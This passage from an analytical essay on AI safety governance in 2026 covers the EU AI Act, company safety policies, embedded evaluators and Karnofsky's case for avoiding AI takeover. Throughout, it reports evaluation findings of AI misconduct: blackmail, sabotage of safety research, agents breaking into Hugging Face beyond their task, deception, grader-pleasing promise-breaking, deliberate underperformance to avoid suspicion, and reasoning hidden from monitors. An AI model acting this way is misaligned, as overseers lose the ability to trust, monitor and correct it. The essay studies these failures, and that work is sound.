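A gap of sixty days between models is not extreme. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. Halving the gap more than halves the chance of a timely fix in the two slower cases, because the repair takes as long as before and leaves less than half the time for noticing the problem. An intelligence explosion would shorten the gap much further. Faster monitoring can make up for much of this, and AI can read transcripts far faster than people can, but this only helps if the monitor doesn't accept the same bad reasoning as the model.

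A correction also has to work in the next model and in slightly different situations. The Jerusalem Post reported that in tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but follow-up research found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them.

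Progress from one model to the next has also been uneven. In tests of whether a model would undermine safety research, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it. Karnofsky's story, discussed later, depends partly on why training in one situation often fails to carry over to another.

### Repair or tolerance

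Commercial aviation is the best example of an industry that learned from its failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Aviation meets all four conditions unusually well. Crashes don't go unnoticed, flight recorders help investigators find the cause, the industry survives, and aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

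People can also learn to accept danger from small failures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers found damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

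Something similar happened at AISI before July. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and by its own account "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Years of uneventful tests probably made open access look safer than it was.

Experiments suggest that how people respond to a near miss depends partly on how they describe it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. Their later work with Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but less careful if they saw it as a disaster avoided. In 2026, AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, while Anthropic stressed how little impact its October cases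 had had. Both statements can be accurate, but AISI's is more likely to lead to repairs.

In 2026, developers and testers repaired their test environments within days or weeks, and they published far more than the nuclear commanders who kept the B-59 incident quiet. This is good evidence that they will make such repairs in future, but much weaker evidence that they can repair the models' conduct, because the newer models' better scores may partly reflect their ability to recognise tests. Repairs such as cutting off internet access during a test also cost a company little compared with withholding a profitable model, so the rules that might require it to withhold one matter.

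Incidents can also reduce outside testing. eWeek reports that after the July incident, Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release tests. AISI had tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by October, but a test run after release can't find a failure before customers have the model.

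## The EU AI Act and the safety rules of AI companies

A company that finds a fault in a profitable new model might withhold the model because the law requires it or because the company has promised to. The European Union has the broadest law on AI, and AI companies have published detailed promises. Legislators and companies have kept revising their rules, and in 2026 both loosened some that had not yet stopped anyone from doing anything.

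### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most other AI would be almost unregulated. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it.

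This scheme barely covered a model with no fixed use. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and the same model could write a poem or screen a job applicant. Late in the negotiations, governments and the European Parliament therefore added rules for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act that bears most directly on catastrophe. The final text requires developers to document these models and summarise their training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic" risks, which the developer has to assess and reduce.

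The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The bans began in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began that August. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but did not.

The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would need had fallen behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows that duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, moved to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products, such as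 medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but members of Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for particular uses of AI, but not its rules for the most capable models. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the rest of the Act, and chatbots now have to tell people that they are not human, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

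### The ban on nudification apps

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. A few weeks after the Commission published its proposal, which contained no such ban, users of the social network X began asking Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok often did. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to the global outrage that followed. Parliament asked for the ban, negotiators agreed to it on 7 May, and it applied from 2 December.

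That is about eleven months from scandal to binding law. The high-risk duties would have taken more than five years from the first proposal, even without the postponement. The ban was quick partly because legislators could add it to an amendment that Parliament was already considering. The harm was also easy to understand, and it was clear which product had caused it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

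Yet an app called DeepNude had already done the same thing to photographs of women in June 2019. Legislators acted in response to the scandal six and a half years later. The harm was serious for its victims, but it left the EU still able to respond.

EU lawmakers wrote the ban more broadly than the scandal required. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it covers systems built to make such images, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them, and people who use AI to make them. The clause on reasonable measures is the important one because it applies to general chatbots as well as specialised apps. The early Factory Acts, which covered only textile mills, had no equivalent clause.

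### American law

American states have relied more than the EU on rules that companies write for themselves. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its current framework, but the company can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

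The US federal government has done less to bind the companies. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of safety "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". By October, Anthropic and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside evaluators.

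### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to put stronger safeguards in place before continuing, and would pause if it could not. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

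On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved some of the most demanding future ones, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions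 to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The main argument is that if a careful company pauses, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much the pause raises the other companies' risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three careless companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, independently of each other, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The total risk is 6.4%. If the careful company pauses, the total risk falls to 5.9%. But if the pause raises the other companies' risk above 2.16% each, perhaps because they lose the benefit of its research, the total risk is higher than it was before the pause.

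If the "careful" company is really as dangerous as the rest, pausing reduces the total risk unless it raises each rival's risk by about a third, to 2.66%. The argument for carrying on is much stronger for a company that is far safer than its rivals, and every company has an incentive to believe that it is the safer one.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that, from the second version onwards, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, though they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, however, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who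 follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such a case and it has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to its log of changes to the policy.

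Anthropic's February decision drew criticism in the autumn. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

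Anthropic's February reasoning is also a reply to this charge, since a company that expects dangerous AI to arrive anyway can want to build it first without contradicting itself. But the reply works only if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, which the signers dispute.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to pause its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks to isolate its systems and expand its monitoring. The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

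OpenAI then concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-security in its own framework. This means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework allows OpenAI to release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI decided that they did.

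Part of its evidence was a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests differed, but the conflicting rankings make it risky to base a release on a company's own results.

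On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release because of alignment tests. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a company under more financial pressure would have released it.

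Besides OpenAI's managers, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can intervene. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, finds this encouraging. But it points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted, and it doubts that the nonprofit is independent enough.

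### Outside assessors and their limits

In September both companies promised to let independent researchers work inside them. Anthropic started first. On 15 October it announced that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access", in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and the company has no veto over their findings, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A month later OpenAI named four groups of assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ a good deal:

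| Assessor | Host | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models, including how much they speed up AI research | Anthropic can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest training run of one type | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
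| Transluce | OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |

On 5 November, METR reported on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. The public now has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has already shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately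 support its conclusion.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its own. Mowshowitz's second article, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme because no one was forcing OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it breaks Altman's pledge.

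Transluce's limit on internal models is a particular problem because a company can use its strongest model for months before selling it, and an AI that does research could cause serious trouble in that time. The board's safety committee, which can ask for a delay, will receive Transluce's full report, but the public and other governments won't see the findings.

### Legal and technical speed

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The EU's postponement of its main high-risk duties is twice as long as that:

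| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 rises from under 1% to 100% | 8 months |
| The Grok scandal leads to a ban in force | About 11 months |
| The EU postpones duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months |
| Those duties go from proposal to application, on the new schedule | 80 months |
| Anthropic revises its first safety policy | 13 months |
| Anthropic revises version 3.0 of the policy three times | 3 months |

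The comparison somewhat overstates AI progress. Astra's perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard one. Researchers also design such tests around what current models can't do, so scores have a lot of room to rise. And a chatbot's progress at unfamiliar games doesn't change a bank's credit-scoring program. For high-risk uses, the speed that matters is how quickly employers and banks adopt AI, which is much slower. Delaying the rules for these uses by 16 months harms people whom a faulty system turns down for a job, but it probably adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

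The rules for general-purpose models will be harder to keep effective. Negotiators settled on the threshold of 10^25 calculations in December 2023. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If that rate held, by December 2026 a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold in 2023 with about a twenty-third of the calculations, and so stay well below it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

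People who favour small steps can point to several good decisions here. The EU avoided enforcing duties before companies had the standards they needed to meet them, and it added a useful ban without reopening the whole Act. Anthropic stopped relying on thresholds it couldn't measure. Each change is easy to reverse if it turns out to be wrong.

Lindblom's method depends on seeing what the last step did, but the EU changed its high-risk duties before any company had followed them. It learned how hard it was to prepare for the rules, but not whether they prevent harm. Anthropic likewise gave up its promise to pause without ever testing it. Companies can revise their policies within weeks, fast enough to keep up with their models, but the policies are supposed to restrain those same companies. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards for the first time and also narrowed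 the security standard they had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such insiders barely affected the risk, and it may well be right, but no one outside the company had to agree to the change.

Slow and correctable law looks adequate so far for ordinary uses of AI. It looks inadequate for the most capable models, because legally binding rules change too slowly and companies' own safety rules, which can change quickly, aren't binding. Outside assessors could partly make up for this if a regulator could act on their findings before a model is released. At present, they report to the company that gave them access and, after redactions, to the public.

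## Karnofsky's story of a careless world that avoids AI takeover

If binding rules for the most capable models stay weak, a lot depends on how hard AI is to align. In "Success without dignity" (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues that even a careless world might avoid AI takeover. In his two earlier stories, AI goes well because a leading company and a monitoring organisation make many good choices, but this essay doesn't assume they will.

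The title is a reply to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that humanity would almost certainly lose to AI and could at best aim to die with more dignity. Karnofsky imagines a world with minimal dignity, in which the groups working on existential risk from AI never become larger or more influential than they were in 2023, and nobody has a surprising insight. He gives that world a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover. This claim is very modest, since it is compatible with takeover being much more likely than not and does not cover the other dangers of AI.

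But even a 10% chance affects what is worth doing. Suppose some improvement, such as better security at AI companies, doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 1% chance rises to about 2%, which hardly matters, but a 10% chance rises to 18% and a 50% chance to 67%. Yudkowsky thinks our chance is close to zero, where only a miracle would help much, while Karnofsky thinks it could well be somewhere in the middle, where ordinary improvements are valuable.

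Karnofsky describes muddling through as a path to safety. The dangerous period lasts until trustworthy AI systems greatly outnumber untrustworthy ones, and he is optimistic about what happens after that.

### From cheap alignment to safety in numbers

The story starts with AI of roughly human ability, which Karnofsky thinks may turn out to be cheap to align. He considers danger likely by default, but says that it depends on several things nobody knows:

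- how often a model can score better in training by deceiving the people who judge it
- whether "do what the supervisor is hoping for" is an easier lesson for a model to learn than "do whatever scores well"
- whether people supervise each step of a model's work or only judge the result
- whether highly capable AI tends to form ambitious goals at all.

In 2023 the answers looked fairly good. Developers trained models mostly on human writing, which gives a model humanlike concepts, and added only a little *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. Karnofsky guessed that this would get worse, and it did. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning, and much of it scores only the final result, so one of the story's best reasons for optimism is out of date.

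He also expected companies to take some precautions for ordinary business reasons. They could train AI "watchdogs" to point out dangers in other AIs, search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves, and train models on their own internal states. Karnofsky admitted that training on internal states might just teach a model to disguise them, but he thought this might be too difficult for a human-level AI.

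If alignment takes few resources, most developers will do it, and aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People can then use the aligned systems to research alignment, find evidence of danger, monitor other AI and enforce standards. The same systems could also speed up research on more powerful and less safe AI, perhaps within months. Karnofsky replies that safety research doesn't have to keep pace forever, because one decisive success could be enough. That success could be an alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as AI improves, or a demonstration of danger so convincing that governments impose strict standards. AI might also become so good at patching security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. So far, AI has found such holes much faster than people have fixed them.

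Finally, the advantage reinforces itself, because people and aligned AIs use their numbers to push for monitoring and standards that keep misaligned systems rare. Karnofsky concedes that a few misaligned systems could still cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence. He doubts that it is, because throughout history some people have wanted to cause mass destruction, and none has managed anything on that scale single-handedly.

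He expects all of this to look terrible up close. He writes that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" to the people inside them, and his examples include the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear war since 1945. These examples show that visible incompetence doesn't guarantee failure, but they are weak evidence of success, because failed ventures look that way too. The smallpox comparison is also limited because that campaign could lose control of an outbreak in one district and go back to it later.

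Karnofsky lists three common objections to the story. AI might become far stronger than its supervisors before they have any aligned systems to help them. Human-level ability might come with ambitious, misaligned goals. Or attackers might win even when aligned AIs are far more numerous. He considers each less than 50% likely, but someone could agree and still expect the story to fail. If each were just under 50% likely, independent of the others, and fatal if true, the chance of escaping all three would be only about 12.5%. Karnofsky may be more hopeful than that, since the objections could overlap and none has to be fatal.

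### Why mostly good behaviour may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, they say that people who really understood what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error, but they don't think anyone understands AI that well. Developers grow modern AI through training instead of designing its parts, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy.

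They agree that researchers can learn a lot from AI that is too weak to be dangerous. But weak systems differ in many critical ways from the first ones that could defeat humanity, and developers would have to deal with all of those differences in advance. This would be very hard even with a mature science. Sable, the AI in the book's disaster story, is not far beyond human ability, so the human-level stage Karnofsky relies on might already be too late.

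The supplement to If Anyone Builds It adds that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a happy ending. For example, it might behave well only while somebody checks its work, or only while it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Both conditions hold during almost any test, but they could stop holding when the AI becomes powerful.

"Mostly aligned" can also describe two different worlds. In one, 95 of 100 AI systems always behave well and five never do, so the 95 can keep watch on the five, as Karnofsky hopes. In the other, all 100 systems are copies of one model and misbehave in the same 5% of situations. Average behaviour is the same in both worlds, but in those situations the second world has 100 misaligned systems and no well-behaved systems to watch them.

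Today's AI looks more like the second world, because a few companies supply the leading models and run a huge number of copies of each. Other agents made the problem worse during OpenAI's cyber-security test, when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it").

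AI watchdogs from a different developer might do better, since the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises showed that models don't all share the same faults. But a careless company might well use copies of its own model, which are cheap and already available.

### Whether errors stay correctable

The two sides can agree about the errors of today's AI and still disagree about whether people will be able to correct AI's errors as it becomes more capable. In July the UK AI Security Institute could still stop every run once it noticed the attacks.

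Each time developers fix a fault in one model, they need the fix to carry over to the next. If it doesn't, they can usually notice and try again. They only have to get it right first time when the new model is able to stop them from trying again. If there are *n* such steps, and a fix carries over with probability *c* at each, the chance of getting through them all is *c*ⁿ:

| Chance that a fix carries over | One such step | Three | Ten |
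|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A world with many AI incidents can still succeed, because failures at earlier steps don't count here. Karnofsky's story works best if a lasting solution arrives early, so that there are very few steps that people can't repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to fail at the first of these steps.

Some researchers think there may be no such steps. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because current methods seemed good enough, as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have progressed very smoothly so far. The AI 2027 scenario disputes these claims about the speed of progress.

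Alignment researchers at the leading companies are less confident. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve along with the models, but he said early in 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, another team leader at Anthropic, called most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

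Joe Carlsmith thinks developers can aim for less than Yudkowsky and Soares demand. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. People could then use its work to make the next generation of AIs safe. This makes the problem easier, but the inputs that matter include the AI's first real opportunity to take control, which no developer can safely include in a test.

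Großmann doubts that anyone can solve alignment once and for all, partly because human values change and partly because no general procedure can verify the behaviour of every sufficiently complex system. The mathematical results behind the second point concern worst cases, so they don't rule out reliable checks for a particular system. But if Großmann is right, Karnofsky's path has to end in institutions that people keep maintaining, and annual risk would matter for as long as those institutions had to last.

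### How far alignment training carries over

No existing AI could take over the world, so nobody can test the disputed premise directly. Researchers can test a smaller version of it by checking whether a lesson taught in one situation carries over to a very different one.

The most encouraging result comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. They mainly blamed safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chats and did not carry over well when the model could use tools and act by itself. In this case, the developers noticed that the training had not kept up with the models' new abilities.

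The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing somebody for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
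| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with the reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The most important row is the last, where the AI in the data never faces a dilemma of its own and only advises a person who does. What the AI learned from this data still carried over to cases where it had to act. The advice data also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. For the best dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

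In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to be about blackmail. Other Anthropic researchers trained two models on documents about different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models adopted different values.

This is good evidence for Karnofsky's first step, because a small amount of well-chosen data repaired a serious fault and a company had commercial reasons to pay for the repair. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

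Their results also show that a fix can seem to work better than it does. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Anthropic used the broader methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 until the paper appeared in May 2026, and presumably also on Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project in July.

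OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports worse results from a similar idea. Researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the later stages of its training. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless. OpenAI's experiment is closer to the hard case, in which later training has some other purpose. However, Anthropic's finished products did improve, so the difference may also come from the documents or the models.

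In December Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a broader and gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is informed by the team's work helping investigate that year's incidents, and it favours Yudkowsky and Soares. It is compatible with the May results, because one method can work well even if most don't. But in a careless world, many developers would use typical methods rather than the best one.

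### Models that learn to please the grader

Karnofsky has also written a story in which a careless world fails. Companies train their models against each kind of misconduct they discover, but the models only learn to avoid getting caught. Some people celebrate when a chart shows incidents falling towards zero.

Apollo Research and OpenAI have looked for an early form of this problem. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what the grader rewards will behave identically as long as those are the same. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues taught two copies of the same model opposite false beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy trained on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means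 and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the model's instructions, because a capable model might recognise them as a test.

Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The researchers tried this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

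| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that honesty scored well, and 13% of the time when it had learned the opposite. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. This closely resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, which is good behaviour that depends on a condition the tester hasn't noticed. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

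The team also ran 14 coding tests in which the disputed preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, though this trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others. When the grader wasn't involved in the conflict, training made little difference. To check the method, the researchers had first applied it to models trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but did worse with the model trained to please users.

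These results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the experiment can't show how often released models behave like this. But it does show that the training that makes models more capable can also make their honesty more conditional. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious".

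Researchers found a way to measure the problem, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's side because people can only correct a fault they have noticed. A model that follows its grader also remains partly under the control of whoever designs the grader, though that control fails when the grader makes mistakes or the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

### AI watchdogs and AI researchers

Karnofsky hoped that aligned AIs would do much of the work of aligning other AIs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a version of this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent took on one known failure, such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the scores to improve the method.

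Across ten failures, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. This supports Karnofsky's hope that AI can reduce the work that alignment takes. But people had already named all ten failures and built public tests for them. The experiment by Chen and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for, which worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

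Most watchdogs read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but more of the reasoning is now hidden. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings may be the most direct evidence on the disputed premise, because they suggest that errors are becoming harder to notice as models become more capable.

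Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with monitors that inspect the activity inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe an early success in which such a monitor found signs, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking its grader, though the model had written nothing about it. Training on internal states, which Karnofsky hoped for, now looks more practical than it did in 2023, but his worry about it also looks more realistic. If a company trains a model until such a monitor stops finding problems, the model may learn to hide them from the monitor too.

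The real world has also put in more effort than Karnofsky's careless one. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes to test AI, and outside assessors have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the amount of effort matters a great deal. According to Transformer, Greenblatt estimates existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, would still consider that much too high. Russell thinks companies need to make AI millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do it without regulation.

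## The AI 2027 scenario: AI research done by AI

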